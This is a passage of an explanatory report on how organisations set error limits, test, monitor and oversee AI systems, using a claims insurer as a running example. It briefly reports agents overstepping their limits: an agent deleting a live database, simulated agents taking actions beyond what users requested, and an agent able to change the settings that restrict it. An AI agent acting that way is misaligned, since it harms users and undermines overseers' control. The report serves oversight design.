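| Address disclosures after a missing safety warning | 1 in 100,000 summaries | After any disclosure, the manager stops the summaries until the team finds the cause |

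The last action doesn't require proof that the model has exceeded the cap, because the insurer would need years of data to prove this.

### Weaknesses in the other starting points

**Cost and benefit.** The fairness of the break-even rule depends on how the insurer estimates *L*. If a summary leaves out a receipt and the insurer underpays a customer by $150, the insurer gains $150. Suppose half of the errors are underpayments and the insurer counts these as costing nothing. The average loss per error falls from $285 to about $143, and the break-even rate doubles to 4.0%. If the insurer counted underpayments as gains, they would cancel out the overpayments and checking would never seem worthwhile. The insurer should count a customer's loss in full, even if the customer never complains.

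**Past incidents.** Claims records and complaints can show what an error costs, so *L* is less of a guess. But they mostly cover errors that somebody noticed, and a single large loss can greatly change the average. Suppose the insurer has records of 400 errors with an average loss of $285. One more error, costing $200,000, would raise the average to $783 and cut the break-even rate from 2.0% to 0.7%, even though the model had not changed. Before that loss, the records would have given no sign that an error could cost so much.

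Rules often require organisations to choose a threshold but don't specify it. The EU AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* argues that no single number could work across the different uses of these systems, but warns that letting organisations choose leaves room for harmful choices. NIST, the US standards agency, tells organisations to set minimum thresholds for approving generative AI but gives no figures (action reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GV-1.3-002*). Where a law does set a number, that number is a minimum for many organisations and may be too lax for a particular use.

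Some researchers have published limits that a deployer could copy. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a maximum of 20 severity-weighted failures per 1,000 requests for internal productivity tools, which include document summarisation. This 2% limit matches the insurer's main limit only by coincidence. The category covers both summaries of meetings and summaries that determine payments, although errors in the two cause very different losses.

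Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, sets a stricter standard for regulated firms. It requires 99% accuracy, identical answers on repeated runs, at least 95% of citations backed by real passages, and confidence scores that help separate right answers from wrong ones. Of 72 combinations of model, task and set-up, 57 passed a one-off demonstration but only 32 met this standard. Ahuja describes these thresholds as one practitioner's view.

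All of these methods can produce a number that looks more certain than it is. If the insurer knows only that *c* is between $3 and $6, *d* between 0.5 and 0.8, and *L* between $200 and $600, the break-even rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 6%. If the measured error rate is 0.2% or 10%, it falls outside that range, and the decision doesn't depend on the exact break-even rate. If it is 2%, the decision does depend on it, and the insurer should spend money on better estimates before debating the exact threshold.

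*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) describes a protocol from Santander's AI research lab. The protocol first requires automation of a job to bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The job must then score below 0.70 on each of four risks, including the loss of staff knowledge and exposure to regulators. A low score on one risk can't offset a high score on another, and no amount of savings can compensate for a failure. The scores look exact, but they depend partly on judgement. Some of the inputs are ratings, and the lab set the weights by consensus, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.71 means very little. The researchers state that the protocol is not official bank policy.

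### Thresholds that deployers have published

Few deployers publish a limit together with the action it triggers. T-Tech, which uses a model in customer support, comes close. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second model scores each proposed action that affects a customer, such as sending a message. The system carries out only the actions that score high enough and leaves the rest to human operators. T-Tech sets the required score so that operators would accept a target share of the automated actions (90%, for example). If monitoring finds a problem with one type of request, the system goes back to asking operators about that type.

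T-Tech's target measures agreement with operators, which is not quite the same as accuracy. Of the suggestions operators rejected, 37.2% involved personal preferences or optional steps, and operators may also have accepted some wrong ones. A separate trial, with about 15,000 customers in each group, is more reassuring about quality. The system cut operators' working time per customer by 39%, with no statistically significant change in how correctly it resolved customers' requests.

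*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the British government's chatbot improved from 76% accuracy in the earliest tests to 90% before Government Digital Service decided to open it to more people. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published government content, and many of the failures were incomplete answers. The developers put accuracy ahead of speed, and the average answer took 10.7 seconds. They also used six criteria, including completeness and consistency, and each change had to aim to improve at least one without compromising the others (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The 90% is a test result, though, and the announcement gives no score below which the government would withdraw the chatbot.

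Alaska's court system began with a much stricter goal for its chatbot, which helps people deal with a dead relative's property. "We need to be 100% accurate," its administrative director, Stacey Marz, told NBC News (*Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly*, 2026). She explained that people could suffer real harm if they acted on a wrong answer. But the team's 91 test questions took too long to run and evaluate, so the team cut them to 16. A chatbot that answered 16 randomly chosen questions perfectly could still have an error rate as high as 17%, and the team's questions were not random, because they deliberately included some that the chatbot had previously got wrong.

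The team had hoped its chatbot would match the help that court staff give, but Marz said the team had changed its goals because of inaccurate and incomplete answers. The chatbot went live in January 2026, according to NACM's *Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026).

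## How can a team show that a system meets its threshold and still does?

The insurer's claims team has set limits for its summaries but doesn't yet know whether the model meets them. It can test the model on past files before release. After release it has to keep checking, because the model, the claims and the surrounding software all change.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a team wants to show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 1%. It tests the system on randomly drawn cases, counts the errors, and calculates the probability that a system with an error rate of exactly 1% would make no more errors than that. The system passes if that probability is 5% or less. Passing requires at least 299 cases if the system makes no errors, 473 if it makes one, and 628 if it makes two.

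This standard rejects most bad systems but also many good ones. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time. It would be more likely to pass a larger test that allows a few errors.

| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a system with a 0.5% error rate passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
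| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 12 | About 1,940 | 82% |

A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a system is over the limit, and the evidence gets weaker the closer the system is to the limit. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers programs that learn by trial and error, notes that the number of cases needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

The team has to choose a row of the table before it starts testing. If it begins with 299 cases, finds one error and carries on to 473, a system with a 1% error rate gets two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to nearly 8%.

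To test the insurer's main limit, 2% of all summaries, the team needs only 149 summaries without an error. The limit on overlooked exclusions is harder to test. It is 0.4% of the claims where an exclusion applies, so the team needs 748 such claims without an error. Exclusions apply to 5% of claims, so a random draw would need about 15,000 files to contain that many. The team could search old files for claims where handlers applied an exclusion, but that would leave out the exclusions handlers overlooked, which may also be the hardest for the model.

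### Rare and severe errors

The insurer also has a cap of one address disclosure per 100,000 summaries, which is far too low to confirm by random testing. A test on old files sends no letters, so it can't produce a disclosure. The team therefore counts missing safety warnings and applies the same cap to them, which is stricter because not every missing warning leads to a disclosure. A summary can omit a safety warning only if the file contains one, so the team can make the test smaller by using only those files. If 1 file in 500 contains a warning, one missing warning per 100,000 summaries amounts to one in every 200 such files. Summarising 598 of them with no missing warnings would then be enough to show that the model meets the cap.

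The insurer receives only 24 of these files a month, but it can add invented warnings to old files. The result then depends on how realistic the warnings are. If the team always puts the warning at the top of the file, it will learn little about how the system handles a real one buried in the notes of a phone call.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses similar reasoning for ordinary software. Testers relying on sampling alone would need three billion runs without a failure to establish a failure rate below one in a billion. If a logical proof rules out failure for most inputs, they need to sample only the rest.

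A team may also need more than 95% confidence when an error would be severe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a regulator who thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who considers releasing an unsafe one 100 times as bad as a needless delay. If the harm would occur in 1% of cases, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without it, and if it would occur in 0.01% of cases, at least 92,097. For harms that rare, a team usually has to rely on monitoring and on controls that don't depend on the model. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also recommend continuous monitoring because people will phrase requests in ways that nobody anticipated before release.

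### Fixing the rules before the test

A test is much less convincing if the team can adjust the system after seeing the results and test again. A system with a true error rate of 1% passes the 299-case test 5% of the time. If the team makes five prompt changes that don't affect the error rate, and runs a fresh test after each, the chance that at least one test passes is 23%.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for checking whether a system meets its threshold. The researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as deciding whether a patient's kidneys were injured after a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence score, and a clinician handled the cases where the score fell below a cut-off. The researchers chose the cut-off using half of the cases, then tested it unchanged on the other half. A system qualified only if the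 lower confidence bound on the combined accuracy of system and clinician met the target. A team that changes anything after seeing the second set of results needs new cases for another test.

Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, one had to send 39.2% of cases to a clinician and the other only 29.6%, so testing the model alone would not have shown a large difference in staff time. However, no clinicians took part. The researchers assumed that review would correctly resolve 90% of the cases sent to clinicians, and their results depend on that assumption.

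Chatrath and colleagues also warn against counting repeated runs of one task as separate cases. If the insurer runs 30 files ten times each, it learns how consistent the model is, but it still has evidence about only 30 files. Several claims from one customer raise a similar problem.

### Using another model as the grader

Reading hundreds of files is slow, so a team may have a second model grade the first one's output. The grader makes mistakes in both directions. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty summaries that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct summaries that it leaves alone. The flagged summaries include some faulty ones and some false alarms:

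flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.97, and it flags 6% of the insurer's summaries. The estimated error rate is 0.03/0.77, or 3.9%. Out of 1,000 summaries, about 39 are faulty. The grader flags 31 of those and 29 correct ones, so almost half of its flags are false alarms.

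The formula comes from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the grader's accuracy. That uncertainty can be large. Suppose the grader grades 3,000 summaries, and the insurer has measured its sensitivity on 100 summaries that handlers marked as faulty and its specificity on 200 that they marked as correct. The 95% interval for the error rate then runs from 0% to about 7%, which is too wide to show whether the system meets a 2% limit.

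Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because 3% of 200 is only six false alarms. If handlers marked 2,000 correct summaries instead, the interval would shrink to between 2.5% and 5.5%, but they would have read 2,100 summaries in total. If they had read 2,100 at random and found errors in 3.9%, they would have had a narrower interval, from 3.1% to 4.7%, without using a grader. This grader would save work only if the insurer could reuse the measurements for many months. A more accurate one might save work sooner.

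*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for testing whether an error rate is below a limit when the grader is imperfect. If the insurer used this formula with its original 300 marked summaries, its model would pass the 2% limit only if the grader flagged fewer than about 2.5% of summaries. Even a flawless model would probably fail, because the grader flags 3% of correct summaries.

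The correction can also produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports error rates below zero for three of four models on a set of films, where the specificity estimate was based on three human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader with a specificity of 0.968 and set the estimated error rate to zero whenever the flagged rate fell below 3.2%.

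Reusing measurements of a grader's accuracy is risky when the model being graded changes. Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. When Fiedler corrected both scores with a single set of measurements, the better model appeared to be 22 or 33 points worse, depending on the grader, and the confidence intervals excluded a tie. The graders were much better at judging one model's answers than the other's. If the vendor replaces the insurer's model, handlers should mark some of the new model's summaries before anyone trusts the corrected rate.

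Komarla and Szymanski recommend a grader from a different model family than the system it grades, because models tend to give higher scores to output from their own family. They also compare the grader's scores with experts' scores for each quality, and have experts keep grading the qualities where the scores differ.

### Why results often lead to no action

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products with language models, in organisations from tiny startups to Fortune 500 companies. Twelve described starting with "vibe checks", trying the system to see whether the answers feel right. Only three were using a model as a grader. Seventeen had trouble turning their evaluation results into improvements.

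One reason was that feedback could be valid but vague. A tester told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising, but the comment did not show whether to change the prompt, the chatbot's persona or the length of its answers. Even a precise score could be hard to trace to a cause, because the fault might lie in the model, the prompt, the search tool or a combination.

A participant who worked on case management software said her colleagues were measuring how well the answers were grounded in customers' documents, but had not decided what to do about a low score. "When I ask if we'd pull the product for bad scores, no one answers," she said.

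The team with the patronising chatbot lacked an agreed response to a fall in its score. Better diagnosis would help too, but a team can withdraw a product or add review without knowing why the score fell, provided it agreed on that action before there was a bad result to explain away. Another participant said that when findings arrive late, the team releases the product anyway and promises to deal with the problem afterwards.

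Van der Maden and colleagues suggest planning the evaluation along with the product. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how to detect it and possible fixes. They also advise keeping a log and changing one thing at a time. This helps find large faults, but small improvements are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 3% to 2%, the insurer would need to check about 3,800 summaries from each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions summarised the same files.

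The interviews took place between February and May 2025, and evaluation tools have probably improved since. The researchers recruited partly through professional networks and relied on participants' own accounts of what they did. Seventeen out of 19 is therefore a poor estimate of how common the problem is across organisations, though its causes seem likely to be widespread.

### A release gate in practice

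A release gate is a set of tests that a new version must pass before release. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, reports on one built for a marketing assistant that had not yet gone to customers. Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the gate ran 38 times. A version had to meet all five limits:

| Measure | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | At least 80% |
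| Context kept across a conversation | At least 90% |
| Response time | Under 15 seconds for 95% of answers |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% |
| Answers that cite a source where one is needed | At least 80% |

Engineers were to review any version that narrowly missed a limit, and any version that scored below 70% of a limit was to be rolled back. The gate rolled back the first two runs in the series, because only 50% of the relevant answers cited a source, and approved 36 others. Both rolled-back runs had completed 100% of their tasks, so a gate based only on task success would have approved them. This is good evidence for setting a separate limit on each measure.

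Maiorano set the limit on task success at 80% to leave a margin below earlier runs, which had scored about 92% to 95%. The limit had no effect during the study because the lowest score in the 38 runs was 91.5%. Scores drifted down over the four weeks, probably because the team kept adding harder tests, and the main set grew from 59 to 133 tests.

A limit based on current performance can detect deterioration, but it doesn't measure acceptable risk. The assistant was failing 5% to 8% of its tasks, and the limit would have let that rise to 20% before anyone had to act. Whether a 20% failure rate is tolerable depends on the consequences of the failures, which the baseline doesn't measure. The same method could approve a system that was never good enough. If the insurer's model were wrong in 6% of summaries at release, a 7% limit based on that figure would allow an error rate far above the 2%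 at which checking pays for itself.

A team can use both kinds of limit. If the insurer's model is wrong in 0.5% of summaries at release, an alarm at 1% could prompt an investigation well before the error rate reaches 2%, the point at which handlers go back to reading whole files.

It is also unclear how well Maiorano's gate measured quality. Two people who judged 60 of the test answers without seeing the gate's verdicts agreed with them 67% and 63% of the time. The second person's agreement was no better than chance. Some of the disagreement is harmless, because the gate had rejected 16 of the answers for being slow, which a reader can't see. But a grading model rejected 9 of the 40 answers the gate had accepted, for faults such as invented product features. No approved version led to a later rollback, but the same gate judged whether one was needed, and no customers had used the product.

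### Monitoring with an error budget

After release, the insurer keeps estimating the error rate from random samples of real work.

An error budget is the number of errors a limit allows over a period. If the insurer allows its chatbot an error rate of 0.5% and the chatbot handles 40,000 conversations a month, the monthly budget is 200 errors. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to predict incidents from test results. It warns that the calculation assumes failures are independent, and that how models compare depends on what counts as a failure, for example whether gibberish does.

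Nobody sees all 200 errors, so the insurer has to estimate the total. Suppose customer service reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a month, which takes about 50 hours at three minutes each. Each error in the sample then represents about 40 errors across the whole month.

| Errors in the sample | Estimated errors in the month | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | Up to 80 | Carry on as normal |
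| 3 to 5 | 120 to 200 | Look for a common cause and postpone optional changes |
| 6 to 9 | 240 to 360 | Stop all changes except repairs, and send questions about cover to staff |
| 10 or more | 400 or more | Switch the chatbot off until it passes a new test |

The estimates are rough, because five errors in the sample are consistent with about 65 to 465 errors in the month. The table still separates good months from bad ones fairly well. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1%, twice the limit, would show six or more errors in 93% of months, while one at half the limit would do so in about 4%.

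A monthly total can hide a bad day. If a faulty update causes 200 wrong answers in one day, about 15% of that day's conversations are wrong, yet the month may still look acceptable. An employee who reads 33 conversations every day would probably find about five errors that day and report the problem the same afternoon. If the insurer reads the whole sample at the end of the month, it will find out weeks too late. A grading model can also help, even without the correction. If the share of conversations it flags suddenly rises from 6% to 9%, and the grading model itself is unchanged, this suggests that something else has changed.

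Each of the 200 errors within the budget may still harm a customer, so the insurer should correct those it finds. The budget for severe errors, such as disclosing an address, should be zero.

### When to test again

Chatrath and colleagues classify changes by how much of the old evidence can still be used. If the insurer only changes its limit or its estimate of review costs, it can recalculate from the existing results. If it redefines an error, for instance to include missing dates, handlers can mark the saved summaries again, as long as the insurer kept the files. If the model, the prompt, the search tool or the mix of claims changes materially, the team has to run the test again. A storm that brings in hundreds of flood claims could require a new test even if the software hasn't changed.

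Running several hundred cases after every small edit to a prompt would be expensive, so the insurer can use a short fixed test for small edits and the full test for larger changes. A 50-question test will almost certainly reveal a new fault that affects 10% of answers, but it has a 61% chance of missing one that affects 1%. Developers will gradually adjust the system to suit questions they see every week, so the full test needs cases they haven't seen.

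### Who may grant an exception

Breaking the rule is sometimes sensible. Suppose the error rate on the insurer's summaries reaches 2.6% after a storm. The rule requires handlers to read every file in full, which would delay payments to families whose homes have flooded, so the claims manager asks to suspend it for two weeks.

The executive who approved the limit should make this decision after hearing from the risk specialists. The manager should not make it alone, because she answers for the delays, which gives her a strong reason to underestimate the errors. The executive might agree to suspend full reading for claims under $1,000 but keep it for larger ones. The written exception should state the reason, the claims it covers, any substitute check and the date it ends. Komarla and Szymanski similarly have teams record each departure from their evaluation rules on a card, with a new version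 for each round of evaluation. Only the board should be able to relax the cap on address disclosures.

Stopping the system should be much easier than keeping it running over the limit. Any handler who sees a disclosed address should be able to halt the summaries without asking, since a needless halt means only a few hours of extra reading. The insurer should also count its exceptions. If the executive grants one every month, either the limit is too strict or the insurer has stopped applying it.

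## When should a person check the output, and in what form?

The insurer's handlers go back to reading whole files when more than 2% of its claims summaries contain a material error. The 2% limit doesn't specify who does the extra reading, how long they may take, or what happens when nobody has time. Without those details, a rule that "a person will review the output" could be met with a quick click instead of a careful comparison.

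### What an oversight rule specifies

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervention, and judges it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To monitor a system, people must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness to act, and an action that is practical at the time. For example, a claims handler who spots an overlooked exclusion but can't hold the payment is monitoring the system without being able to intervene.

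The insurer might turn these conditions into the following rule.

| Part of the rule | The insurer's version |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | The 8% of claims with the highest value, every file with a safety warning, and a random 5% of the rest |
| Reviewer | A handler with two years' experience of that type of claim |
| Evidence shown | The summary next to the file, with page numbers, and the policy's full list of exclusions |
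| Time | Four minutes on average, no more than 40 summaries a day, and no penalty for taking longer |
| Powers | Correct the summary, reject it, hold the payment, or halt all summaries |
| Record | What the reviewer opened, what she changed and why, and how long she took |
| No reviewer free | The claim waits one working day, then a handler decides it from the file without the summary |

The page numbers cut the time for a check from six minutes to four because the handler no longer has to hunt for each fact. But she can use them to check only the facts the model included, so she also needs the list of exclusions to spot any the model omitted.

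Teams easily forget the last row. If a request counts as approved after an hour without an answer, requests go through unchecked when the team is busiest, which is probably when mistakes are most likely.

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed that two appointed overseers might each leave the job to the other. These trials suggest that the template can help people find gaps in an oversight plan, but they did not measure whether it reduces errors.

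The framework also separates people who correct single outputs from those who repair the system and those who enforce laws and contracts. The handler can fix a summary but not the search tool behind it, so she needs a way to report an omission she keeps seeing.

### Four forms of review

| Form | When it suits | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior review of everything | Errors are severe or irreversible, volume is low and the work can wait | The queue outgrows the staff |
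| Review of flagged cases | Volume is high and the flag predicts errors | The model is confident when it is wrong |
| Sampled review | Volume is high and people can correct errors later | A single error is unacceptable |
| Live monitoring with power to stop | Work is fast and harm builds up gradually | One action does the damage in seconds |

Whether an error can be undone matters as well as how severe it is. The insurer can apologise and pay a customer the missing $1,500 a month later, but it can't take back an address once a violent man has it. Reviewing a sample of outputs afterwards is reasonable for many payment errors, provided somebody corrects the errors found, but it is too late to prevent a disclosure.

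Live monitoring works only if errors build up slowly enough for a person to intervene. If a faulty update makes the chatbot give 200 wrong answers over an eight-hour day, a supervisor who switches it off after an hour prevents about 175 of them. Nobody watching a screen could have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. People are also bad at watching passively for long periods, as Gaube and colleagues point out, so the supervisor needs an alarm.

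Reviewing flagged cases is efficient only if they are more likely than other cases to contain errors. At a 2% error rate, the insurer's 12,000 summaries contain 240 errors. Suppose handlers check the 1,200 summaries in which the model reports the least confidence. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, they will find about 24 errors, as they would in a random tenth. If 8% of the flagged summaries are wrong, they will find 96, but the other 144 errors will be in summaries that weren't flagged. The insurer can learn whether low confidence predicts errors only by checking some of the unflagged summaries too. It has reason to doubt that it does, since the models in Akimitsu's economics experiment rated problems as easier when an irrelevant passage had made them harder. Flags based on facts, such as a missing document or a large claim, don't depend on the model's reported confidence.

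### What the insurer can afford to check

Checking all 12,000 summaries at four minutes each takes 800 hours a month, which is more than five full-time jobs. The insurer could instead check the 8% with the highest value (960 summaries) and a random 5% of the other 11,040 (552 summaries). Those 1,512 checks take about 101 hours, or two thirds of one job.

To compare the plans, suppose the error rate is 2% everywhere, handlers catch 70% of the errors in what they check, and all checks happen before payment. An uncaught error costs an average of $1,500 in high-value claims and $179 in the rest, so the overall average is still $285. At the same wages as before, a four-minute check costs $2.67.

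| Plan | Hours | Errors that get through | Loss from those errors | Wages | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 0 | 240 | $68,000 | $0 | $68,000 |
| High-value claims and a 5% sample | 101 | 219 | $47,000 | $4,000 | $51,000 |
| Check everything | 800 | 72 | $21,000 | $32,000 | $53,000 |

The second plan catches only 21 of the 240 errors but prevents almost a third of the losses. It misses 147 more errors a month than full checking, all of them in smaller claims. By the break-even formula, checking is worthwhile when the error rate exceeds 0.25% for high-value claims and about 2.1% for smaller ones. If the random sample shows an error rate well above 2.1%, the insurer should go back to checking every claim.

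The totals are so close that the choice should depend on other considerations. The second plan gives the least protection to customers with small claims, some of whom may badly need the missing $150. It can also miss uncommon faults, because the random sample has only a 42% chance of including a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 of the smaller claims.

The value of a claim also doesn't indicate whether the file contains a safety warning, so the insurer's trigger includes every file that does. There are about 24 a month, so checking them all adds at most 96 minutes.

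### Permissions for agents

An agent may take dozens of actions to complete one task, so approval rules usually depend on the kind of action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It classifies actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. The gate blocks safe actions if the categories are too coarse, but categories that are too fine are hard to maintain.

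The insurer's software team could adopt these permissions:

| Action | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Read code and logs | Allowed, with a record |
| Edit files in the test copy | Allowed |
| Change a live system | An engineer approves each change |
| Buy computing capacity | Allowed up to $50 a purchase and $300 a day, then a manager approves |
| Delete live data, read passwords or change its own permissions | Blocked, so a person must do it |

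*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) reports a similar arrangement in use on a platform for scientific computing. The platform's agents can read freely and edit files in the user's project folders, but they need confirmation to write anywhere else or submit a computing job. The developers applied this rule to the rest of the user's home directory because an agent could otherwise change the settings that restrict it.

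The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, gives a payment above a set amount as an example of a step that needs approval. A limit on each payment is not enough, because an agent that may spend $50 at a time could spend $5,000 over 100 purchases. The insurer therefore needs the daily limit too.

Some deployers publish stricter rules. The software company Convictional requires a person to review each agent action that involves customers, their data or live systems, and tells employees not to approve actions they do not understand. A developers' guide at the University of Cambridge bars agents from password managers. It also tells staff never to approve a password prompt they did not trigger, because a prompt caused by an agent looks the same as their usual one.

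Stanford University's *AI Security Framework*, which is non-binding guidance, includes a tested "kill switch" and, for each agent, an identity that its owner or the security team can revoke in one action. Staff should reclassify an agent when it gains new tools or data, or after a near miss that reveals an unknown risk.

The limits should be outside the agent, in the payment system or the database. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. No program can perfectly sort every possible piece of code into harmful and harmless before it runs, but a monitor that sees every action and can stop it can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified list of actions. The proof doesn't show that filters make many mistakes in practice, and somebody still has to choose the right actions to ban.

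### The cost of asking too often

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of Claude's requests to run a command or take a similar step. Most of these requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they seem to examine some proposals.

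Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers at work may do better. Anthropic used the results to promote its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

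Developers' own accounts also suggest that attention fades. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of being faster.

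Some people turn off an agent's requests for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Standing rules that users write themselves may not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved actions one by one, another relied on a model's review, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

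The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 11, but this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that approved everything. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Users had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The result suggests that an employer who wants a firm boundary should set "never" rules centrally, although it does not prove that writing rules made people more permissive, because Yan compared whole designs.

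In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action also blocked slightly more than the automatic review did, the opposite of Anthropic's result. The tasks and the number of requests both differed, and 18 requests may be too few for people to tire. An insurer can reasonably rely on a person if its agent makes a handful of consequential requests a day, but probably not if it makes hundreds.

Suppose each of the software team's 600 monthly changes takes 50 actions. If every action needed approval, engineers would receive 1,500 requests each working day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible. At that rate, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would reduce the requests to 12 a day. The estimate relies on Claude's classifications, and an agent that works on live systems may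 well take more irreversible actions, but the reduction would still be large.

The insurer could also have engineers approve a plan at the start and the finished change at the end. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the coding agent Devin as an example of this design. The higher rejection rate for plans in Anthropic's data gives the design some support, though people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous. Plan approval also can't catch an agent that departs from the plan, so the insurer would still have to keep the blocked actions blocked.

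For medium-risk actions, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests notifying the user and allowing a short period, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. This works only if the user sees the notification in time. The book also suggests that software could learn to approve whatever a user always approves. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. Their warning seems right for consequential actions, since the software would otherwise gradually turn tired engineers' approvals into company policy.

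Experienced users already seem to be moving from approving actions in advance to monitoring them. In Anthropic's data, new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as active supervision, but the figures are weak evidence that users were catching dangerous actions, because the common reasons for interrupting included supplying missing technical context and losing patience with a slow response.

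### Deciding what not to automate

Before choosing a form of review, an organisation can ask whether a model should do the job at all. The University of Vermont prohibits AI systems from making autonomous decisions about people. The Santander lab's protocol sets a limit of 0.70 on each of four risks and also determines what role people keep.

Under Rodríguez Arias and colleagues' protocol, people keep a job if automating it would bring too little benefit, destroy too much unwritten knowledge or leave the organisation unable to cope with a failure. If the main problem is exposure to regulators, AI does the work and a person supervises. If the main problem is customers' or employees' trust, AI assists and a person decides. A job that passes every gate still gets a supervisor if the weighted average of its risks is 0.60 or more, so a job with four risk scores of 0.65 would need one.

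The researchers applied this to four illustrative jobs. They assumed a saving of 50% for each, so a calculation based only on savings would have treated all four alike. They would automate invoice entry and have AI assist managers' coaches. People would stay in charge of sorting technical incidents, which scored 0.82 on loss of resilience, and reviewing software architecture, which scored 0.80 on loss of knowledge.

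Some of the protocol's results are odd. In two other examples, AI approves loans under supervision but only assists an adviser in a bank branch, although a wrong loan decision could easily do more harm than poor advice. The protocol also triggers a warning when automated steps make up at least 80% of the working time in a process, but not if regulation requires a person at any step. One compulsory signature would therefore prevent the warning, even if nobody could still do the other steps by hand.

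Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have no results yet from checking the protocol against past decisions, and they have not measured whether two analysts would score a job similarly. They acknowledge that a company could adjust the weights to justify cuts it already wanted. They propose a signed record of every change, which makes such adjustments easier to discover but doesn't prevent them.

The concern about lost knowledge is sensible even without the scores. The insurer could have each of its 40 handlers process 15 files a month without a summary. This would cover 5% of the files, keep the handlers in practice for when the model fails, and provide a current human error rate for comparison.

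### Does the reviewer just take the blame?

Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations and designers can use individual overseers as scapegoats for failures. The University of Vermont tells staff that they are responsible for all actions an agent takes on their behalf. This policy is fair when an employee chooses to use an agent and can restrict what it does, but much less fair when the employer chose the agent, set its permissions and requires staff to use it.

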